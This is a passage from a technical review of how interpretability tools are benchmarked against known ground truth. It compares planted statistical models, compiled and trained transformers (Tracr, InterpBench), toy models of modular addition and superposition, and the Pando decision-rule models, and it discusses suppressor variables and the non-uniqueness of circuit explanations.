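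Hitchcock and colleagues then retrained the transformer on data weighted toward small or large h, and measured the height of the tallest cluster in the lattices it generated. As predicted, the networks trained mostly on small h learned to produce connected lattices faster. The loss alone and the size of its gradient predicted this less clearly. This result is stronger support than a correlation because the prediction could have failed. But it concerns which data teach a skill fastest and doesn't explain how the transformer decides whether to fill a site. The method also depends on sampling settings whose influence they did not study systematically.

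The infinite lattice has a critical density of about 0.593, which lies within the tested range of h. Nothing special appeared near it, probably because 256 sites are too few.

### Known features and missing limits

A critical density is a property of the data, not a threshold for inference like the one in the spiked matrix model. Neither percolation study has such a threshold, and the best achievable performance is mostly unknown for the planted dictionaries as well.

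| Test | What the experimenter knows | Best possible performance |
|---|---|---|
| Plascencia's dictionary | All features and coefficients | Estimated sample size for exact recovery, if no features are nested |
| Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary | All features and coefficients | The same estimate, if features are equally common |
| SynthSAEBench | All features and coefficients | Unknown, but supervised probes reach an F1 of 0.974 |
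| Percolation clusters | All hidden values and the tree | Estimated with nearest neighbours |
| Percolating lattices | The generating rule | Known for cluster height (16 rows), not calculated for the predictions |

The estimates in the first two rows come from statistical physics. In the simplest case, there is no noise and each of the m features is active independently with probability ρ. A set of P activations in n dimensions contains nP numbers. The unknowns are the nm entries of the dictionary and about ρmP non-zero coefficients. The data contain more numbers than there are unknowns when

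P/m > α/(α − ρ), with α = n/m and α > ρ

*Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning* (2013) uses the replica method to derive the same condition for exact recovery. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (2013) also finds that the number of samples needed grows only linearly with problem size when α exceeds ρ.

For Plascencia's dictionary without nesting, α is 0.25 and ρ is 1/32, so about 293 activations should be enough, and the SAEs had 262,144. For the equally common features of Korznikov and colleagues, 4,000 should be enough. These numbers assume ideal inference with unlimited computing time, and the replica method does not prove them. Still, Plascencia's SAEs had so many more activations than the estimate that a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the diffuse phase.

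It is less clear whether an efficient algorithm can get near these limits. The 2013 paper on blind calibration also calculates a boundary below which sampling from the posterior probably takes too long to be practical. Its version of AMP worked very well when the dictionary was roughly known in advance, but when the dictionary was almost entirely unknown, it broke down at the moderate sizes the researchers could simulate. Experimenters therefore can't yet compare an SAE with AMP as a dependable optimal baseline, although they can for the spiked matrix.

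*Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* (2014) offers the most complete candidate for a ceiling on performance. It uses AMP and the replica method to predict the lowest possible error for dictionary learning, including with noise. Problems in which the number of features grows with the number of dimensions are much harder to analyse than the spiked matrix, which hides a single list of numbers. *Graphical model for factorization and completion of relatively high rank tensors* (2025) reviews later attempts to analyse them, including a new version of the replica method by Barbier and Macris. The 2014 predictions are therefore best treated as estimates to check against simulations.

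The same review describes simulations from *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* (2024) of a related problem, recovering a matrix X from a noisy version of the product XXᵀ. The simulations show an abrupt transition between a regime where one can only remove noise from the product and one where X itself can be recovered. Plascencia's SAEs similarly reconstruct activations well without finding the features, but the SAE or its training is a likelier cause than such a limit, because the data contained no noise and, without nesting, nearly 900 times as many samples as the estimate requires. Adding noise to data from the same dictionary until recovery should become impossible would show how far from that limit each type of SAE begins to fail.

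## Compiled transformers and toy models, weighed against planted models

A planted dictionary such as the one in SynthSAEBench gives exact answers about features but involves no computation to explain. An experimenter can get exact answers about a computation by writing it as a program and building a network that runs it. Other researchers train tiny networks normally, then work out what the networks do. Both approaches are alternatives to planted models as a source of test cases.

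### From a three-line program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feedforward block (MLP) does. A select operation marks which positions each position reads from, and an aggregate operation averages the values at the marked positions. Together, select and aggregate correspond to an attention head.

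This program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", it produces these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

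Tracr represents the program as a graph and works out every value each variable can take. It translates the first line into a feedforward block that acts as a lookup table, and the other two lines into one attention head. It sets that head's attention scores to about 100 for selected positions and 0 for the others, so softmax gives the selected positions nearly equal weights and the rest almost none. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. The finished model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, with 12 for the input and one each for is_x and frac_prevs.

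The experimenter now knows exactly what each layer does. The first feedforward block computes is_x, the second attention layer computes the average, and the remaining two layers do nothing. The experimenter also knows which of the information present in the model affects its output. For example, the residual stream has a dimension for the token "a", so a probe for "a" would succeed perfectly, yet replacing "a" with "c" never changes the output.

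Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Most are zero, and each variable keeps its dimensions through every layer even if the program uses it only once. Variables also line up with single dimensions, so anyone can read them directly from the activations. A trained network tends to spread its variables over many dimensions and reuse those dimensions. An interpretability tool might therefore pass a test on compiled models by exploiting these differences, and Lindner and colleagues recommend treating such a test as a minimum requirement.

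They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. The model above still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model also reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It represented the target position as a single number instead of giving each position its own dimension. Even this light training changed how the network represented a variable, so the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly.

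### Training a network to follow a program

Another way to get more realistic weights is to train a network from scratch and penalise it for departing from the program. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training. The experimenter assigns each variable in the program to a part of the network, runs the network on a base input and a source input, and then repeats the base run with one part's activations copied from the source run. Making the same swap in the program gives the correct output for the altered run, and the loss penalises any other output.

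Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes "a and b". Its hidden units are h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b. It outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. In the program, h₁ should stand for a and h₂ for b. Suppose the base input is a = 0, b = 1 and the source input is a = 1, b = 0. Copying h₁ from the source should make both variables true, but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs false. Six of the 32 swaps fail in this way. After one training update on such a swap, all 32 succeed and the network's ordinary behaviour is unchanged.

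If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the network responds to these swaps exactly as the program does. But the guarantee does not cover parts of the network that the experimenter left unassigned. For example, a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one unit might also have two other units that output x and −x. These cancel in every run, including runs where the experimenter swaps the assigned unit, but swapping only one of them changes the output.

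Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, closed this gap with a strict version of the method, which combines three losses:

- The interchange loss makes the assigned parts respond to swaps as the program's variables do.
- The strictness loss penalises any change in the output when the experimenter swaps an unassigned part.
- The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when there is no swap.

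InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, 85 trained on Tracr programs and one on a simplified account of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Each transformer has a known circuit, the set of components that carry out the task. In the 16 main networks, swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9 percent of outputs, and usually none. Some of these components had large effects when the networks were trained without the strictness loss, which penalizes such effects. The trained weights were also distributed much more like those of ordinary transformers than Tracr's weights are.

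Which components appear to belong to the known circuit can depend on the intervention. In one network, swapping the components outside the circuit had no effect, but setting one of them to zero typically changed about 75 percent of the outputs. The strictness loss allows this because swapping a component that always contributes the same amount changes nothing. Whether such a component belongs to the mechanism is partly a matter of definition, so benchmark designers have to state which intervention they used to define the answer key.

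Gupta and colleagues then tested five methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes connections one by one, restoring any whose removal noticeably changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns by gradient descent which components to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, did not show which of the two was better. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC performed about as well as a method that averages gradients over several points, while a simpler gradient method did poorly.

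The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Their gradients were unusually small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right output, which would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The hand-made circuits are no safer as a standard, because Gupta and colleagues found components outside the accepted circuit in GPT-2 that affected the output more than some inside it.

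### Scoring explanations and scoring scores

InterpBench has since become the basis for several other tests. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses the programs to label the parts of each circuit, because finding a circuit does not explain what its parts do. The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 circuits and 163 components. Each component has a written description and one of five tags. For instance, in a network that calculates the fraction of x tokens, the feedforward block is tagged "indicator" and the attention head "aggregator".

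A language-model agent receives the circuit and a few inputs and outputs. It proposes a role for each component, tests the proposal with interventions, and revises it if the test fails.

| Model running the agent | Correct tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
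| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The tags are the easiest part, since 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and always giving that tag would score 44 percent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, including their own, and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with human judges' grades. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but failed more often when testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run. This kind of grading isn't possible with any planted model in the preceding sections, because nobody has a list of what each component in those networks does.

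Researchers also need to know whether faithfulness, their usual score for a circuit, scores the correct circuit above incorrect ones. Faithfulness measures how little the network's output distribution changes when an experimenter replaces all signals from outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took ten InterpBench circuits and made altered versions of the same size by exchanging some true components for false ones. It compared each circuit's faithfulness with how often the circuit gave the intact network's answers on new inputs.

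When the replacement signals came from other inputs, an altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the true one in at most 9 percent of comparisons per task. These higher-scoring circuits were worse by less than half a percentage point on average, so the errors hardly matter. Replacing the signals with zeros caused far more serious errors. On one task, the altered circuit then scored higher 72 percent of the time, and in those cases its rate of agreement with the intact network was 61 percentage points lower than the true circuit's. This fits the earlier finding that components outside InterpBench circuits can supply constants. Zeros also caused many reversals in an ordinary language model that compares years, so the problem is not limited to InterpBench.

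Geng and colleagues suggest that the replaced signals put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact network. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of the 100 errors they selected, which supports this explanation for those cases. However, they judge a circuit's quality by its behaviour, which does not directly show which circuit contains more of the true mechanism.

An exact list of connections allows a more direct check. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 16 held-out networks by how well they rank the circuit's connections above all the others. In one version of this test, ACDC had a median score of 0.979 out of 1. But the true circuit typically contains only about 6 percent of the connections, so a method can score well overall and still rank many wrong connections near the top. When Tan and colleagues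 limited ACDC to as many connections as the true circuit has, a median of 71 percent of its choices were correct, and it found 56 percent of the true connections.

They also found that one form of subnetwork probing preserved the networks' behaviour better than their own method did, but was worse at identifying the known connections. Without a known mechanism to check against, subnetwork probing would have looked like the better method.

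### What 21 failures in 30 imply

To get more test cases, Tan and colleagues applied InterpBench's training procedure to 30 further programs from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs. One program did not compile within the time limit, and the networks trained for 21 others failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs. The remaining eight were usable.

Tracr compiled each of the 29 programs into a transformer that runs it, so the failures must come from the training procedure or from the shape of the new networks, whose attention heads have half the internal dimension of Tracr's. Better tuning might fix some of the failures. Gupta and colleagues chose the weight of the strictness loss separately for each of their main tasks, with values from 0.4 to 10, and found that its effect varied widely between tasks. The 30 programs may also have been harder than average, since InterpBench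 already included 59 others from TracrBench.

Even so, with a failure rate of 72 percent, an experimenter cannot expect a trained network to follow just any program they write. Training a network to put each variable in a prescribed place apparently can interfere with learning the task. Tan and colleagues do not report whether the same networks could learn these tasks without that requirement, so the failures do not show that the programs are unnatural. But they do introduce a selection effect, because the networks that remain run the programs that are easiest to force. A tool's score on those networks may not predict how well it works on mechanisms that are hard to force. The realism of forced algorithms, which is the second half of Furman's dilemma, is therefore a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

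The benchmark is also less varied than it looks. Tan and colleagues compared 84 of InterpBench's circuits and found that 48 were duplicates of eight others. They removed those 48 and three more, leaving 33.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can avoid forcing a network by training it normally on a simple task and then working out its mechanism. The best-known example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Nanda and colleagues found a small transformer that places each number on a circle and adds the angles. At 30 degrees per hour, 10 and 3 become 300 and 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1.

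Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. It has to multiply the two numbers' coordinates, which attention makes possible. They found that a similar network with fixed, uniform attention used a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, doubling the angle requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily produce.

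Both algorithms use circles on which adjacent numbers differ by an angle w. For inputs a and b, their scores for a candidate answer c are

Clock: cos( w(a + b − c) )

Pizza: |cos( w(a − b)/2 )| · cos( w(a + b − c) )

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes no difference to which answer scores highest, but it makes the score depend on how far apart the inputs are:

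| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |

If the inputs are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is at the centre and all answers score zero. Trained networks get around this by using several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues also used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite.

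*The Clock and the Pizza* reduced the uniform-attention network to a single circle and found that the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. It also compared the effects of small changes to the two inputs. A small change to either input has the same effect on the midpoint used in the Pizza account, but its effect on the product used in the Clock account depends on the other input. The gradients for the two inputs had a similarity of 0.99 in the uniform-attention network and 0.33 in the standard one. Together, the formulas and internal tests give much stronger evidence than a probe for the circle, which would succeed in both networks.

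Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention each network kept. As they increased this amount, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at higher levels. All the networks compared had the same task and training data, and all reached perfect accuracy. The algorithm found in one modular-addition network therefore can't serve as ground truth for another with slightly different settings.

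Most of the networks fit neither account. Only 34 percent of the single-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of the networks with two to four layers. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Anyone who uses modular addition as a test case therefore has to analyse each network first, and if that analysis relies on the same kind of tool as the one being tested, both could be wrong in the same way.

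### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues introduced a smaller model whose mechanism is much easier to read, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The input x is a list of n features, most of them zero. The network compresses it into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the network. The experimenter can read these directions from the weights and use them to calculate exactly how the features interfere.

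Suppose five features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and every bias is −0.31. If one feature is active with strength 1, its own output is 0.69. The two nearest features get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and ReLU sets the negative values of the other two to zero. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, they partly cancel, so both output zero, while the inactive feature between them outputs 0.31. The arrangement works only if features are rarely active at the same time, which explains why the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* store more extra features as the features get sparser.

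It also maps how the network's representation of features changes with their sparsity and importance, and reports that equally important features form regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly peculiar to the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that represent all the features from those that represent more than m but leave some out. An omitted feature's column in W is at or near zero, so the m hidden numbers contain almost no information about it. Omitted features are therefore good negative controls, because a tool that reports finding one in the hidden numbers is wrong.

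The model is therefore a better test of feature-finding tools than modular addition, even though its mechanism is only a single matrix used twice. But its features arrive as separate inputs, so the network does not have to infer anything, whereas it would in a planted model.

### Decision rules in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues planted the ground truth in a real language model by training 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about cars, films or breaches of a safety policy. Each input lists ten fields, and a random decision tree determines the answer from one to four of them. In one safety example, the answer is yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

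The experimenters also controlled what the models learned to say about their decisions. They trained one group of models to cite the true rule and another to cite a false rule based on different fields, and gave a third no training in explanation. Recovering a rule shows little about a tool's value if asking the model would have revealed the same rule.

A separate language model used ten labelled examples and the output of one tool to predict the trained model's answers on other inputs. The table gives its average accuracy in percent, with a margin of error of about two points.

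| Added information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients, helped in every column, but asking the model to explain its decisions worked at least as well when its explanations were true. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues say this is because gradients mostly tracked which fields affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input.

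Inspecting the model's internals gave only a modest benefit, even with the best tool. A program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without using the internals, scored 77.1 percent without explanation training and 78.5 percent with false explanations, though it was given the information that the rule was a tree. With four fields, relevance patching reached only 61 percent, while always giving the more common answer could score up to 60 percent.

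As in most planted models, the ground truth in Pando is about the model's behaviour. The experimenter knows which fields determine the answer, but Zhong and colleagues do not claim that Gemma stores the rule as a tree.

### The approaches side by side

| | Tracr | InterpBench | Toy models | Pando | Planted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism known? | Yes, every weight | Yes, by component | After analysis | No, only the relevant fields | Usually not |
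| Is training natural? | No training | No, extra losses | Yes | Yes, fine-tuning | Usually |
| Is the best achievable error known? | Yes, zero | Yes, zero | Zero for addition | Zero for the network, estimated for an observer | Often, and above zero |
| Can difficulty be tuned? | By program | By program, if training succeeds | By size or sparsity | By tree depth | Continuously, by noise or sample size |
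| Is there a regime where nothing can be found? | No | No | For omitted features | No | Yes, below a threshold |
| How many tasks exist? | Any RASP program | 86, many with duplicate circuits | A few | One type of rule, 720 networks | Perhaps a dozen families, unlimited datasets |
| How close is the task to language? | Counting, sorting, brackets | The same, plus one sentence task | Not close | Closest | Mostly distant, grammars nearer |

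Compiled models are clearly stronger on the first row. With them, an experimenter can mark an explanation of one attention head right or wrong, or count the connections in a circuit that a tool missed. Among planted models, only a student that has specialised comes close, because the experimenter can match its neurons with the teacher's. However, InterpBench's answers cover only whole components, not how each one encodes its variable. The compressed sorting model shows that this encoding can change while task performance stays the same. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate SAEs because their networks are small and have few features, which is a related limitation.

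Natural training matters because it produces mechanisms that few people would have programmed, such as the Pizza algorithm, or networks that average two pieces of evidence and correct the result in a later normalisation step. A compiled benchmark contains only algorithms that someone has thought of, so it cannot test whether a tool can find an unfamiliar one. Planted models can produce unfamiliar algorithms, but someone must then establish the mechanism by other means.

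Knowing the best achievable error is more useful when that error is above zero. In sorting or modular addition, every perfect network gives the same answers, so you can't tell from the answers which algorithm it uses. In the spiked matrix, PCA and AMP must disagree on hundreds of signs, and on tree data the exact probabilities reveal which correlations a network has learned. This advantage is hard to get with Tracr. Lindner and colleagues note that RASP cannot express computations that raise or lower the probabilities of different outputs, so compiling a transformer that runs belief propagation would require extending the language.

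Planted models also offer the finest control over difficulty. An experimenter can change the signal-to-noise ratio by any amount, and theory often predicts where recovery will start to fail. Pando has only four depths, and a harder InterpBench program may not train at all. Toy models are easy to adjust, but adjusting them can change the mechanism as well as the difficulty, as when networks switch from Pizza to Clock.

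The other approaches also have negative controls, but these mainly test claims about what a network uses. A head outside an InterpBench circuit, or one of Pando's irrelevant fields, can show that a tool wrongly reports something as used. The information may still be present in the network, so a probe that finds it isn't mistaken. In a planted model below its recovery threshold, even a claim that the network contains the signal must be false. The closest equivalent is the set of features that a superposition model has left out, although the experimenter has to check the trained weights to identify them.

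Each approach offers less variety than its raw task count suggests. Pando's 720 networks all learned the same kind of rule, and many InterpBench programs share a circuit. Planted models can supply unlimited data, but mostly from a few well-studied families, and researchers have not yet assembled them into a common benchmark.

The main weakness of most planted models is that they don't resemble language. A noisy matrix has almost nothing in common with a sentence, and grammars are closer, but their words have no meaning. Compiled models are hardly better, although methods developed on them may transfer to language models. Khan and colleagues applied their agent to a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's explanations matched an earlier human analysis for eight of the ten components, but that analysis could be incomplete.

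## What must be checked before a planted model can score a mechanism claim

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x1 = y + d and x2 = d, and has to output y, where y is a planted sign and d is unrelated noise. The rule y = x1 − x2 makes no errors, even though x2 on its own carries no information about y. If the network has learned to subtract, an interpretability tool that marks x2 as important is right about the network. But a benchmark that counts an input as important only when it is statistically associated with y would count this as a false positive.

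The experimenter in this example knows everything about the data and still has the wrong answer key for the mechanism.

### Inputs that help without being informative

Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduces the problem with almost the same example. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a noisier version. Their x1 is the sign plus noise with standard deviation s1. Their x2 is pure noise with standard deviation s2, and its correlation with the noise in x1 is c. The best rule weights the two inputs in the ratio

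w2 / w1 = −c s1 / s2

In one of their examples, c = 0.8, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5, so the ratio is −1.01. The best rule therefore gives the uninformative input about as much weight as the informative one. It gets 97 percent of the signs right, compared with 87 percent for x1 alone.

Wilming and colleagues then calculated the importance scores that common attribution tools give each input under this rule. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP they considered all give x2 some importance. Pattern gives it none, because it scores each input by its covariance with the network's output. In the noise-free example the output is y, and d has no covariance with y. Pattern's score is correct as a measure of association, but a developer who concluded from it that the network ignores x2, and deleted that input, would ruin the network.

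In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) defend association as a requirement because people use importance scores to look for confounders, form scientific hypotheses or choose treatments. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and a network uses age only to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure. A doctor who learns that age is "important" may wrongly conclude that it predicts the disease. Haufe and colleagues also object to judging tools by ablation. Deleting x2 lowers accuracy, so ablation rewards tools that highlight x2, though this is appropriate when the claim is about mechanism. They accept that a developer may want to know only which features a model uses, so the disagreement is mostly about purpose.

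In the spiked matrix, the association criterion would exclude almost every relevant entry. Suppose the question is whether signs 1 and 2 agree. Only one entry, Y_12, is associated with the answer on its own, and only very weakly. Nearly all the evidence comes from pairs such as Y_13 and Y_23, which tend to have the same sign when signs 1 and 2 agree. Each entry in such a pair is independent of the answer on its own, because sign 3 is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With N = 10,000, a key built by testing entries one at a time would exclude all but one of about 50 million entries, although PCA and AMP use all of them.

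### Planted pictures and hand-set networks

Suppressors have affected real benchmarks. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) planted T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in images of 64 by 64 pixels and trained three kinds of network to classify them. The answer key lists the pixels of the shapes. The paper tested sixteen attribution tools on images with backgrounds of plain noise, smoothed noise or photographs. The tools usually scored worse with smoothed noise than with plain noise. In two of the four tasks with smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that ignores the network did better than nearly all the tools.

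Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors. Smoothing makes the noise under a shape resemble the noise around it, so a network can use the surrounding pixels to estimate the noise and subtract it. A tool that highlights those pixels may be describing the network correctly and still score lower for it. The scoring is lenient when a network uses only some of the planted pixels, which Clark and colleagues consider equally correct, but it penalises importance assigned to pixels outside the shapes. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), also defines importance by association.

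These grounds do not excuse the tools. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. Networks trained on the first set clearly relied on the watermark, since their score for separating the classes (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer helped distinguish them.

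The results from the five attribution tools barely reflected this. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance they assigned to that area, while the network's training set explained at most 3 percent. Some of that importance may be legitimate even for networks trained without watermarks, because an unfamiliar mark can still change the output. But a tool that describes networks should distinguish one that relies on the watermark from one that does not.

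Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) address this uncertainty in *AttributionLab* by designing the network as well as the data. They first show why designing the data is not enough. In one of their synthetic datasets, the planted features were objects at the centre and edge of the image. A trained network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a tool that correctly ignored the centre would have been penalised.

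One network whose weights were set by hand decides which of several colours covers the most pixels by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. To detect the value 127, for example, it takes the output of a unit that is on for values above 126 and subtracts the output of one that is on for values above 127. A pixel counts as a given colour only if its red, green and blue values all match. Every pixel that matters is therefore known, and all of them matter equally.

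Integrated gradients, which compares an image with a blank baseline, failed the test with the usual black baseline but passed when Zhang and colleagues used the images' true background, dark grey. DeepSHAP found the right pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a popular substitute for ground truth, which inserts pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how the output changes. Its ranking of the tools correlated at 0.42 with the true ranking. When the researchers made the network behave erratically on unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do, the correlation fell to 0.02. Unfamiliar states probably also explain the misleading circuit scores that Geng and colleagues got by zeroing activations.

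Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They treat passing their test as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method, much as Lindner and colleagues do for compiled transformers.

### Many explanations of one network

Even a researcher who can intervene freely on a network may find more than one mechanism that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

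When every possible circuit in this network was run as a network of its own, 85 gave the right answer every time. Each of these circuits allowed an average of about 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and matched neurons to each algorithm's variables. It found 159 assignments that passed every interchange test, in which activations are swapped between two runs, and these included assignments for both algorithms.

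The raw counts may exaggerate the problem, since some circuits presumably differ only by a harmless neuron. But two algorithms that both score perfectly in one network do conflict. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for networks that perform many tasks.

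To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and the choice of map is another source of ambiguity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also reports an experiment that achieved 100 percent accuracy on interchange tests with randomly weighted language models that could not do the task. Linear maps do not have this problem, but restricting a test to them assumes that the network encodes the variables linearly.

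One pragmatic reply to these results, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, although the two are based on different underlying quantities. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but a benchmark has to mark answers right or wrong, so its designer must specify which differences between explanations count as errors.

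Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation account for the parts of the model it leaves out as well as those it includes. InterpBench's strictness loss enforces roughly this.

One can also ask a coarser question, such as whether the network carries forward its previous estimate. That question can have a single answer even when thousands of different sets of neurons qualify as the circuit. Teacher-student researchers already do something similar when they accept a student's neurons in any order.

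### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found statistically significant activity using a standard analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings from networks with random weights. Attribution maps, probes, SAEs and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of such networks.

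The paper proposes a simple test. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

In one example, probes at every layer of the language model BERT did far better than guessing at whether a film review was positive, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 20 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies.

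The negative result for film reviews is weaker than it sounds. With 20 randomised copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result loses significance at the usual 5 percent level if even one copy scores as well as the trained network. The trained network's advantage also grew in later layers. Randomised copies are very easy to make, and 99 of them would allow p-values as low as 0.01.

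An untrained network preserves information about its input, so a probe that succeeds on one can correctly show that the information is present, but not that the network learned to extract it. Below-threshold data contain no recoverable signal, so they test the weaker claim that the information is present. A test needs both untrained networks and below-threshold data because each reveals errors that the other can miss.

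*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats comparison with random networks as a low bar. It goes further and proposes that researchers state in advance which questions about the network an explanation must answer, which explanations they will admit, and how they will measure error. These choices make it an objective matter which explanation is best, though several may be equally good.

### Choices made by the researcher and the grader

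*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, July 2026) shows how much depends on such choices. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and asked whether an ordinary version of a network used the same circuit as a version trained with 75 percent of its weights constrained to zero.

Sheng and Fu found low overlap between the connections in the two circuits, sometimes close to chance, but high overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads. Many heads had tied scores, however, and the high figure depended on a fixed tie-breaking rule that presumably picked the same heads in both networks. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell sharply.

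Some circuits for multi-rule proofs contained components missing from the circuits for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Removing these components damaged performance on the multi-rule proofs and left the single-rule proofs largely intact. This specific prediction about behaviour held up better than judgements about whether two circuits were "the same".

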